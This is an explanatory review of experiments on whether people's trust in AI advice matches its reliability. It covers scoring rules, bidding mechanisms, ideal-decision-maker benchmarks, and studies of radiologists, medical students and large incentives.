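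## Measuring whether people's trust matches the adviser's reliability

How often people follow advice or decline to answer depends both on how reliable they think the adviser is and on the payoffs. To find out whether people's trust is calibrated, researchers therefore have to measure beliefs separately from behaviour. They also need a standard for judging the behaviour.

### Changing only the penalty

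In August 2026, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky of Clemson University registered *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial that measures beliefs and behaviour separately and varies only the penalty for mistakes. They planned to recruit 400 people and finish collecting data on 7 October, but had not published any results by early December.

Participants count objects in images like those in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. They do three sets of 30 tasks, with a time limit on each. Everyone earns 25 cents for a right answer, while the penalty for a wrong one is 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. The AI is right two-thirds of the time in every group. Each set starts with a balance of $4.50, so penalties reduce money participants already have.

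The table shows what following the AI is worth, assuming that an unanswered task earns nothing, since the penalty applies only to wrong answers. The last column is for someone who counts correctly 90% of the time and dislikes each count as much as losing 10 cents.

| Penalty (cents) | Average earnings from following the AI (cents) | Break-even against leaving the task blank | Break-even against counting oneself |
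|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 8.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 37.5 | 4.2 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The researchers chose the AI's accuracy so that following it would pay at every penalty. Someone who knows how accurate the AI is but can't finish a count in time should therefore accept its answer in all three groups. The penalty matters more to people close to a threshold. The person in the last column should follow the AI when the penalty is 12.5 cents and count the objects themselves when it is higher. Someone who thinks the AI is right only 55% of the time should leave a task blank rather than follow the AI when the penalty is 37.5 cents, but not when it is lower.

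If people facing heavier penalties follow the AI less but give the same estimate of its accuracy, the payoffs have changed their reliance without changing their trust. If their estimates are lower too, they may be confusing how costly errors are with how common they are, or they may have checked the advice more carefully and noticed more mistakes. Knowing when people are asked about accuracy would help separate these explanations, but one passage in the registration puts the question after the first recommendation and another puts it after the first full set of tasks with AI.

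The trial also records looking at advice separately from using it. Participants press one button to reveal a recommendation and can press another to enter it as their answer. Someone who reveals the advice and then enters a different number has considered and rejected it. Many experiments can't distinguish this from ignoring the advice. Participants can also type in the recommended number, so presses of the second button may understate how often they follow the AI.

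The researchers calculate that the trial can detect a difference of 1.9 percentage points in accuracy between working with and without AI. All 400 participants do both. Comparing how much the AI helps at two different penalties involves only about 133 people per group. If the variation between people is the same, the difference would have to be nearly 5 points to be detected as reliably.

### Paying people to report what they believe

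Chupak and colleagues pay participants for accurate beliefs about the AI using a quadratic scoring rule. In a simple version, a person reports a probability *r* that the AI's next answer is right, then receives 10 × (1 − (1 − *r*)²) cents if it is right and 10 × (1 − *r*²) cents if it is wrong. Someone who thinks the chance is two-thirds would expect to earn 7.8 cents by reporting that, 7.5 by reporting 50% and 6.7 by reporting 100%. Scoring rules like this are called "proper" because no other report can earn more on average than an honest one.

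Simpler rules can reward exaggeration. If the payment were 10*r* cents when the AI is right and 10 × (1 − *r*) cents when it is wrong, the same person would expect to earn 5.6 cents by reporting honestly and 6.7 cents by claiming to be certain. The bets in the experiment on confidently wrong answers can also reward exaggeration.

The Clemson trial uses a more detailed version in which participants spread tokens across bins that represent different levels of accuracy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI's accuracy is between 60% and 70%, and a 40% chance that it is between 70% and 80%. A quadratic rule that pays between nothing and $1 would pay them 76 cents on average for dividing their tokens 60:40, but only 60 cents for putting them all in the likelier bin. How widely people spread their tokens also shows how sure they are. Someone who puts every token near 67% and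 someone who spreads them evenly from 35% to 100% have almost the same average estimate, but the second person has much more to learn by trying the AI.

These rules have two practical problems. The incentive to be precise is small, since misstating a probability by 10 percentage points in the simple version costs only a tenth of a cent on average. Risk-averse people also have a reason to report a probability closer to 50%, because that makes the two possible payments more equal. In their experiment with photographs of faces, Kovach and colleagues avoided the second problem by using the score as the chance of winning a fixed bonus. There are then only two possible outcomes, so anyone who wants the bonus should maximise their chance of getting it.

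### What a bid for AI access measures

Before the third set of tasks in the Clemson trial, participants bid for access to the AI's recommendations. The trial uses the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, as Anthis and colleagues did for their diagram tool. The mechanism draws a random price between 5 cents and $1.05, and anyone who bids at least that price pays it and gets access.

Suppose access is worth 60 cents to someone. If they bid 80 cents and the price is 70 cents, they overpay by 10 cents. If they bid 40 cents and the price is 50 cents, they miss a gain of 10 cents. Bidding 60 cents avoids both mistakes. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), which used the mechanism to value AI-generated text, argues for it over rating scales because people can give a high rating without paying anything. The rule takes some explaining. In *PRISM-X* (2026), where people bid for subscriptions to AI assistants,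 the researchers checked participants' understanding by asking what two fictional bidders would have to pay.

Chupak and colleagues predict that participants will pay more for the AI when the penalty is higher. This makes sense if the AI helps people avoid mistakes, because preventing a mistake is worth the reward plus the penalty. But they also predict that people with AI will attempt more tasks, and copying the AI's answer to a task they would otherwise have left blank is worth less when the penalty is higher. The table compares the two effects over 30 tasks.

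| Penalty (cents) | Value of raising accuracy by 5 points (cents) | Value of copying five answers that would have been blank (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 56 | 63 |
| 25 | 75 | 42 |
| 37.5 | 94 | 21 |

Bids could therefore rise or fall with the penalty depending on how people expect to use the AI, even if they all agree about its accuracy. The highest price may also be too low to measure what some people would pay. For someone who couldn't answer any questions without the AI, access would be worth $3.75, $2.50 or $1.25, depending on the penalty. Any bid of $1.05 or more guarantees access, so this person has no reason to bid differently in the three groups.

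The researchers plan to compare each bid with the gain the person should expect, given their own estimates of how often they answer correctly with and without AI, and with the gain they actually made in the first two sets. Someone who expects to gain 50 cents but gains 10 has misjudged how much the AI helps. Someone who expects to gain 10 cents but bids 50 may be paying to avoid the work of counting. Participants aren't paid for accurate estimates of their own performance, so those estimates may be less careful than the ones about the AI.

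Anthis and colleagues also asked participants how many attempts each diagram would take, because a bid alone doesn't show the reasons behind it. The question had separate answers for "the tool can't do this" and "I couldn't work out the prompt".

Anthis and colleagues also found that errors on easy diagrams affected bids only slightly more than errors on hard ones did, but lowered people's ratings of AI's usefulness by 0.09 points more. They suggest that errors may change beliefs without changing what people will pay. The evidence is weak, because the *p*-value of 0.036 comes from a test that looked for an effect in only one direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The ratings were also about AI in general, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", while the bids were for a particular tool.

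### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

The Clemson trial's question about accuracy tests whether people know how often the AI is right, but not whether they know when it is right. Researchers often blur this distinction. Benk and Sokol point out that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, for example by counting how often people agree with the AI, even though the two ideas are different.

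A common method is to record people's answers before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases where the person and the AI disagree into four groups, according to which of them was right and whether the person switched. Cases where they agree can't be used to measure reliance, because the person would give the same answer whether or not they relied on the AI. Like other counts of errors, this method does not take the payoffs into account.

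The framework from Guo and colleagues also covers only disagreements, but it compares people's earnings with those of an ideal decision-maker. The assembly-line game has no first answer, so applying their method to it means treating the "compute" button as the alternative and counting every round. Suppose a player accepts 90% of Marvin's right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones, which makes 78% of all recommendations. At +4/−16 and 80% accuracy, the four quantities in their framework are:

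| Quantity | Meaning | Cents per round |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | The better of always and never following the AI | 0 |
| Rational benchmark | An ideal decision-maker who uses all the information available about each case | 3.20 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | An ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the player does | 3.12 |
| Behavioural performance | What the player actually earns | 1.92 |

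The most that anyone can gain by choosing when to follow the AI is 3.2 cents, the difference between the baseline and the benchmark. The player misses out on 1.28 cents of this. Of that shortfall, 0.08 cents is "reliance loss", from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and 1.20 cents is "discrimination loss", from following it in the wrong cases. Expressed as shares of the 3.2 cents, as in the paper, the losses are 2.5% and 37.5%.

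By Guo and colleagues' definition, this player relies on Marvin slightly too little, because they accept 78% of its recommendations and the ideal player accepts 80%. Counting errors would instead suggest that they rely on it too much, because they accept 30% of its wrong recommendations. Simply making them more suspicious wouldn't necessarily help. If they accepted half as many right recommendations and half as many wrong ones, they would earn half as much.

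The paper's definitions exactly fit an example in which a person and an AI each give a first answer. Suppose they both answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with 4 cents earned for each right answer and 16 cents lost for each wrong one. They agree on 70 questions and get 60 of those right. On the other 30, the AI is right 20 times and the person 10 times. Always following the AI would earn nothing on average, while someone who always knew which of them was right when they disagreed would earn an average of 2 cents a question.

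If the person follows the AI on 20 of the 30 disagreements, they rely on it exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, so their reliance loss is zero. But if the AI is right in only 14 of those 20 cases, they get 78 answers right and lose 0.4 cents a question. They would have done better by following the AI every time.

### How much suspicion the payoffs justify

The ideal decision-maker distinguishes good advice from bad as well as the available information allows, but real people often can't. Signal detection theory, originally a way of studying how people detect faint signals in noise, describes how someone with limited ability to tell the two apart should behave. It separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes wrong advice from right, and the criterion is how much evidence of an error they need before rejecting advice.

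*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses this theory to define calibrated trust. A person should reject advice when what they see is at least β times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. When rejecting advice earns nothing, the best value of β for an adviser with accuracy *a* is

β = *aG* / ((1 − *a*)*L*).

At +4/−16 and 80% accuracy, β is 1, so a player should reject a recommendation whenever the evidence even slightly favours an error. β is also 1 in every other game with a zero-value baseline, because *aG* then equals (1 − *a*)*L*. At +10/−10, β rises to 4, and the player should accept Marvin's recommendation unless the evidence against it is strong.

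The player who accepts 90% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones behaves as if β were about 2, under the theory's standard assumption that the evidence follows two normal distributions with the same spread. With the same sensitivity and a β of 1, they would accept 82% of right recommendations and 18% of wrong ones, or 69% overall, and their earnings would rise from 1.92 to about 2.03 cents a round.

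So the player accepts slightly less advice than someone who knows the error boundary would, but more than is best for someone with their limited ability to spot errors. If designers can teach people the boundary, they should expect people to accept more advice afterwards. Otherwise, they should encourage a little more caution, though this would recover less than a tenth of the lost earnings.

The theory also explains why a test shouldn't reward people only for catching errors. Someone who pressed "compute" every time would catch all of Marvin's mistakes but earn nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors and penalising people who "correct" them.

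Elder et al., in *Knowing When to Pass*, measured sensitivity and bias separately in a betting task whose payoffs encouraged risk-taking. People with a more reliable AI had higher sensitivity, but their general bias for or against betting didn't change. The AI helped mainly by showing people when not to bet, and they gave its recommendations too little weight.

### Too little reliance or poor discrimination

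Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments and reached some different conclusions. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations hadn't improved results because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

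In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering their answers too. The task was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Having them make their own prediction before they saw the AI's prediction reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. The original analysis had found no clear difference in accuracy.

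The main version of the reanalysis exaggerates discrimination loss. Almost every case in these experiments was different, so the calculation effectively assumes that the ideal decision-maker could tell from each case whether the person or the AI was right. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together. Discrimination loss also combines two problems, misjudging the AI and misjudging oneself. The method covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't fit tasks like the apartment experiment, where people could settle on a price in between.

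Relying too little on advice can be a larger problem than failing to tell good advice from bad. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

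Based on these averages, the AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, and people ended up with about 17.5 right answers. An ideal decision-maker who followed the AI as rarely as they did would have got about 23 right, and one who could follow it as often as needed would have got all 34. By this rough calculation, about two-thirds of the loss came from relying on the AI too little and one-third from poor discrimination between its right and wrong advice. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is unrealistic for cancer diagnosis.

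Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having the person and the AI decide independently and asking a second person to settle disagreements. In all ten datasets they analyzed, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

People may also misuse good advice by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of AI advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly, so advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger. Suppose a blood test makes a disease 80% likely, and an AI recommends treatment based on the same test. A doctor who treats the recommendation as independent evidence might raise their estimate to 94%, although they have learned nothing new.

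### Experiments without a right answer

An ideal decision-maker has to know the payoffs and the odds. Hullman and Hartline, who also worked on the benchmark, and their co-author Kale argue that researchers can't criticise participants' decisions unless participants had this information too (*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, 2024; published as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, 2025). In a blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), Hullman says more bluntly that many experiments are uninformative "because the decision task is defined too loosely".

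In a simplified version of one of their examples, participants decide whether to book flights with advice from an AI that predicts delays, and lose 50 cents for booking a late flight or rejecting a punctual one. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how many flights are late. If half are late, and the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, a predicted delay is 80% likely to happen and the participant should reject the flight. If only one flight in ten is late, a predicted delay is just 31% likely to happen and the participant should book. A researcher who counts every ignored warning as underreliance would be criticising participants for not knowing how often flights are late, which nobody told them.

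Hullman and colleagues distinguish four ways people can fall short even when an experiment gives enough information. Participants may start with the wrong expectations, misread the information on the screen, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose badly given what they believe. In the film experiment, for example, people with AI fell short mainly because of what they believed rather than how they acted on it.

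Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Four were described too vaguely to tell, and the remaining 25 did not give participants enough information.

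The paper reports that over 70% of studies failed "at best", but that figure includes the four unclear ones, and 64% definitely failed. Two authors split the assessment of the studies between them and discussed only the difficult cases, so the exact numbers depend partly on individual judgement, but the problem was clearly common. Only seven of the 39 studies judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay. Some studies told participants how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests but showed them examples on which its accuracy was different.

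The Clemson trial's registration doesn't mention telling participants how accurate the AI is, and asking them to estimate its accuracy would make little sense if they knew it. A participant who starts out believing that the AI is right half the time is therefore wrong but not necessarily unreasonable. The researchers can still test whether people's choices make sense given their own beliefs. Because a proper scoring rule encourages participants to report those beliefs honestly, the researchers can also calculate what each person should do at a different penalty.

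Kovach and colleagues faced the same problem with their unexplained age recommendations. When people don't know how an AI produces its advice, Bayes' rule gives no single correct response without further assumptions. They therefore compared models of how people actually responded. Models in which people move partway towards a belief that fits the recommendation predicted people's estimates better than modified versions of Bayes' rule did. The comparison doesn't show whether people should respond differently.

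### How researchers pay participants

Many studies also leave the payoffs unclear or pay the same whatever people do. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by online workers, published up to November 2023. Base pay appeared in 83 papers, bonuses in 52, and both in 47. These totals imply that 36 papers mentioned only base pay, although the review reports 41. Eight papers didn't mention payment.

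Flat pay gives people no financial reason to check advice. Most participants probably make some effort anyway, but researchers have to guess how much each person cares about being right.

Bonuses don't always solve the problem. One scheme in the review paid 5 cents for a right answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. With a free option to decline, following an AI would earn money on average even if the AI was right only 29% of the time. Another study paid $5 to anyone who scored above 65%, which gives people little reason to care about any one answer once they are far above or below that mark. In a third, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone.

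Kaur and colleagues found that researchers usually chose payment amounts without explaining why. Only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected their results, and only five described how the researchers explained the payments to participants. Some researchers may have explained the payments carefully without reporting it, but readers can't judge whether participants understood what they stood to gain or lose. The review recommends that researchers first decide what behaviour they want to encourage, then choose the base pay and any bonus to match, and publish their reasons.

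### When participants have other goals

People may not try to maximise their earnings even when the payment rule is clear. Someone in the Clemson trial might ignore the AI because they enjoy counting, want to test themselves or feel that copying is cheating. Someone else might accept a doubtful recommendation to save effort because they value the time saved more than the money they expect to lose. The benchmark would count the lost money as a mistake in both cases.

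Hullman and colleagues accept that people have other goals, including during experiments, but argue that vague instructions don't reveal those goals. If participants guess differently at what the researchers want, the results mix different tasks, and nobody can say who performed badly. Hullman and colleagues use the ideal decision-maker as a fixed point for measuring how far behaviour departs from a stated goal, without claiming that people are perfectly rational. Researchers who don't want to set a goal can still test whether an AI changes what people do, as long as they don't call the changes better or worse.

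This reply justifies stating the payoffs, but people can still lose money for reasons other than poor judgement. Researchers can account for some of people's other goals by measuring them. For example, they could pay people to solve tasks without AI, find the lowest rate they would accept, and include that effort cost in the benchmark. If checking a recommendation would earn someone 2 cents more but they would need 3 cents to do the work, skipping the check would no longer count as relying on the AI too much.

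For goals that money can't easily represent, Hullman and colleagues suggest first studying what people in a real setting value, then giving new participants a scoring rule based on those values. This would show how well participants could pursue someone else's goals, though they might care less about those goals than the people who hold them.

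## Doctors using AI under different incentives

Most experiments so far paid volunteers small sums for unfamiliar tasks, and the volunteers lost money for their own mistakes. Doctors have years of training, and their mistakes mainly harm patients. Experiments with radiologists and medical students, and studies that offer very large payments, suggest that pay readily changes choices people can make at will, such as how many medicines to prescribe, but does much less to improve their judgement.

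### Radiologists and chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. For each medical condition, the radiologists reported the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

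Most chest conditions have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can show that a heart is enlarged. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to read every case, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those specialists.

By that standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists. When comparing a patient who had a condition with one who didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the patient who had it 85% of the time. The best combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have done so 88% of the time. But when the researchers used the consensus of the other participants as the standard instead of the five specialists, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists.

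When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't become more accurate. The estimates differed from the specialists' yes-or-no verdict by an average of about 23 percentage points with or without the predictions. Seeing the patient's history reduced this error by 4%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions.

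### Two mistakes in combining evidence

The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists revised their estimates:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds without AI.

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the AI's prediction if the condition is present divided by its probability if the condition is absent. If this evidence were independent of the radiologist's, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 69% if the evidence is independent, but it rises to only 34% with the weights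 in the model.

The second mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray the radiologist has read. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, the radiologist sees a shadow and says 50%, and the AI's prediction is 30%. Because 30% is twice the usual rate, the prediction looks like further evidence of disease, and under the model the radiologist's estimate rises to 56%. But if the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, the radiologist's estimate should probably fall.

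The researchers grouped the assessments by comparing how much the AI's prediction added to the radiologist's knowledge with how much it would have added if the prediction and that knowledge were independent. The last row below is a weighted average of the others.

| What the AI's prediction really added | Share of assessments | Observed change in error (points) | Change with ideal use (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
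| At least as much as it seemed to | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Less than it seemed to, in the same direction | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Evidence in the opposite direction | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |
| All assessments | 100% | +0.2 | −7.7 |

Ideal use of the AI would therefore have cut the radiologists' errors by roughly a third, but actual use didn't reduce them on average. Trusting the AI more wouldn't necessarily have helped, because it would also have strengthened the changes they made in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions.

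### What a missed disease costs

The experiment had no payoff table for right and wrong diagnoses. Instead, Agarwal and colleagues inferred the relative costs of errors from the radiologists' choices. Someone who weighs these costs should recommend follow-up when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed disease,

where *p* is the probability that the condition is present. The median radiologist behaved as if a false alarm cost half as much as a missed disease, which means recommending follow-up when the probability is above one in three. This describes the radiologists' habits and not necessarily the true harm to patients. They knew that the cases were old, so neither kind of mistake could hurt anyone.

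Accuracy alone is a poor measure of doctors' decisions when some errors do more harm than others and disease is uncommon. The specialists found each of the two main conditions in about 15% of cases on average, while the radiologists recommended follow-up in 31%. The radiologists' recommendations matched the specialists' assessments 73% of the time. Someone who never recommended follow-up would have matched them about 85% of the time but missed every case of disease.

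The researchers calculated the best division of work between radiologists and AI for a range of dollar costs of a missed disease. A radiologist's reading costs about $10. If a missed disease costs $100, the reading is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one missed disease, or two false alarms, in every ten patients. If a missed disease costs $10,000, preventing one per thousand patients is enough. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should therefore decide almost every case alone when a missed disease costs less than $100. When the cost is high enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI.

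### A $120 bonus for accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues also offered some of the radiologists, chosen at random, a chance to win a $120 bonus. Their chance of winning depended on how accurate their probabilities were, under a rule that rewards honest reporting.

The bonus had no clear effect on radiologists' accuracy (*p* = 0.95) or time spent (*p* = 0.37) in joint tests across all four combinations of information. Without AI or patient history, the average error was 22.1 points whether or not they could earn the bonus, with a 95% interval of about 2 points either way.

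The bonus may have increased radiologists' reliance on the AI, but the evidence is weak. When radiologists had no patient history, seeing the AI's predictions moved them 3.3 points closer to the AI without the bonus and 5.4 points closer with it. When they had the history, the figures were 3.4 and 4.5. The difference without patient history would be statistically significant on its own, but a joint test of the bonus's effects on closeness to the AI was not significant (*p* = 0.17). The direction matches the apartment experiment, in which performance pay made people give more weight to good advice.

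This is a weak test of whether money matters to doctors, because the incentive was small for such well-paid people. The researchers set the rule so that about 30% of participants in a pilot would win. If extra care raised a radiologist's chance from 30% to 40%, it would be worth $12, or 20 cents for each of the 60 patients that most participants read. At the researchers' estimate of $3.60 a minute for a radiologist's time, that pays for about three seconds per patient. Most participants also earned a fixed fee per case, which gave them a reason to work quickly.

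The radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients provide a more informative comparison for real stakes. They were responsible for living patients, yet they disagreed with the specialists in 19% of judgements about the two main conditions, about as often as the participants did. The difference between the groups was close to zero, with an interval of about 3 percentage points either way. The groups may have differed in skill, and software had to convert the radiologists' written reports into yes-or-no answers, but the result gives no sign that participants were careless because the patients were no longer at risk.

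### Paying medical students by the prescription

The pay schemes varied much more in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (Wang, Wei and Xue, 2024). In this experiment, 120 medical students in Wuhan answered 20 questions from a question bank for China's medical licensing exam, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation and explanation from ChatGPT. Each question described a patient and listed five medicines, only one of which was right. Students could prescribe one or two. A random draw decided which set of answers counted for payment, and students didn't learn which answers were right until the end.

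Each of three groups of 40 students had a different pay scheme. To represent the patient's interests, the researchers also donated money to a charity for children with cancer, depending on the student's answer. The table gives all payments in yuan (1 yuan is about 14 US cents).

| Answer | Fixed pay | Pay per medicine | Aligned pay | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right medicine only | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
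| Right medicine and a wrong one | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| One wrong medicine | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two wrong medicines | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Prescribing one wrong medicine instead of the right one always cost the charity 6 yuan. It cost students on aligned pay 4.5 yuan and other students nothing.

If the second medicine has a chance *r* of being the right one, adding it changes the charity's expected payment by 6*r* − 2 yuan and a student's expected aligned pay by 4.5*r* − 1.5 yuan. Both changes are positive when *r* is above one in three, so under aligned pay, adding the medicine benefits the student whenever it benefits the patient. Fixed pay gives students no financial reason to choose either way. Pay per medicine gives them 2 yuan for adding a second medicine, however unlikely it is to help.

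| | Fixed pay | Pay per medicine | Aligned pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two medicines prescribed, before AI | 24.3% | 58.1% | 26.0% |
| Two medicines prescribed, after AI | 16.0% | 42.9% | 9.8% |
| Right medicine included, before AI | 56.3% | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Right medicine included, after AI | 77.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Charity payment per question, before AI (yuan) | 4.89 | 4.87 | 5.45 |
| Charity payment per question, after AI (yuan) | 6.32 | 6.09 | 6.46 |

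Paying students per medicine more than doubled the share of answers with two medicines. These students included the right medicine more often than those on fixed pay, but the extra wrong medicines cancelled out the benefit to the charity.

Wang and colleagues count every answer with two medicines as overuse, because students knew that only one was right. But this means they judge the choice by information the students didn't have. A student torn equally between two medicines would earn the charity an average of 5 yuan by prescribing one and 6 by prescribing both, so some of the "overuse" was sensible caution.

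Many students also gave up money they could easily have earned. Before seeing the AI's advice, students who were paid for each medicine prescribed only one 42% of the time. Each time, this cost them 2 yuan and saved the charity at most 2 yuan on average. They may have cared about prescribing properly, or they may just have been used to exam questions with one answer.

### What the AI's advice changed

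Advice gives students less reason to hedge by adding a second medicine. ChatGPT was right on about 74% of more than 800 questions in the bank, which leaves each of the other four medicines an average 6.5% chance of being correct. A student who trusted it that much would need a strong reason of their own to add one of them.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the AI reduced overuse by 62% under aligned pay, compared with 34% under fixed pay and 26% under pay per medicine. But in percentage points, the reductions were nearly the same under aligned pay (16) and pay per medicine (15), and smaller under fixed pay (8). The difference between aligned and fixed pay was only borderline statistically significant (*p* < 0.10), so this is weak evidence that advice works best when doctors and patients share interests.

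The ranking also seems to have changed in the 2025 *Journal of Health Economics* version. According to *AI Support Reduces Unnecessary Treatment and Improves Accuracy*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, unnecessary treatment fell most under fixed pay and accuracy rose most under aligned pay, the reverse of the earlier figures. In March 2025, Wang and colleagues registered a further experiment with familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the published results may include new data.

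The AI's advice increased the charity's payments more than changing the pay scheme did. Before the advice, the charity received 0.56 yuan more per question under aligned pay than under fixed pay. Under fixed pay, the advice raised the amount by 1.43 yuan. No group answered a second time without AI, so part of that increase may come from having a second chance to think. The students on aligned pay were also about a year further into their studies, and after the researchers adjusted for such differences, it was no longer clear that these students had initially been more accurate than the fixed-pay group.

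With the AI's advice, students in the aligned group earned the charity 6.46 yuan per question. They would have earned about the same, 6.44 yuan, by always prescribing only what the AI recommended, assuming it was right on 74% of the 20 questions. As with the radiologists, people using AI did no better than the AI could have done alone.

Students who scored higher on practice questions were less likely to switch to the AI's answer. These students would more often have chosen that answer already, so they had fewer answers to change, and the result need not mean that they resisted advice. When the researchers also counted agreement with the AI as following its advice, ability made no clear difference.

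### A month's income for a right answer

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether larger payments improve judgement where small ones don't. In the study, 1,236 university students in Nairobi solved problems that people often get wrong. Some could win a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, which was more than the median participant's monthly income.

The larger bonus made students spend 39% longer on each question, but it clearly improved their answers only on puzzles like the one about the bat and ball, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. Shaw and Nave's participants, who improved with a bonus and feedback, were solving puzzles of this kind, so their results may be a poor guide to how money would affect diagnosis.

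Another problem was about diagnosis. Of women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Among 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance (8/103) of having cancer. People usually guess much higher. On this problem and a similar one about car accidents, about 11% of answers were close to correct with the small bonus and 8% with the large one, a difference that could be due to chance.

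When the bonus was small, presenting the same information as counts of people, with a diagram, raised the share of correct answers to 25%. This helped more than multiplying the payment by 100. The information people saw also mattered more than the reward in the maze and fact-checking experiments.

Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, most of them researchers in experimental economics, to predict the results. The respondents expected performance to improve by about 25% when the bonus rose from the small amount to the large one, and their predictions were too optimistic for every type of problem.

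None of the students had AI advice, so the experiment doesn't show how large payments affect reliance on it. But it shows that extra effort may not help someone who lacks the right method. Camerer and Hogarth call such methods "cognitive capital" and argue that people build it up over years, not during an experiment lasting an hour or two. In the studies they reviewed, going from no payment to a small one changed average performance more often than going from a small payment to a larger one. In one case, stiff penalties for inaccurate forecasts made people experiment more and perform worse overall.

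Pay might have a larger effect over a longer period, because a doctor who earned more each year for accurate decisions would have a reason to study how an AI fails. Single-session experiments can't measure this effect.

### From experiments to clinics

Some effects do seem to carry over to trained people, at least in direction. Medical students prescribed more when they earned more for each medicine, and the radiologists' bonus may have moved them towards advice that was better than most of their own estimates. Money can also increase effort, as the Nairobi students' response times show, although the $120 bonus was probably too small to make radiologists try much harder.

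These effects are unlikely to be the same size in other settings, because they depend on how the payments compare with people's usual income and how much extra effort can improve the answer. Two yuan had a large effect on prescribing because adding a medicine takes almost no work. A hundredfold increase in the bonus had little effect on students' answers to probability problems because most of them didn't know how to solve the problems.

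Expertise makes the results harder to predict. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall. But DHInsights, a health technology site, describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which doctors tended to trust an AI even when test results contradicted it. Experience didn't reliably predict which radiologists benefited from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately benefited more.

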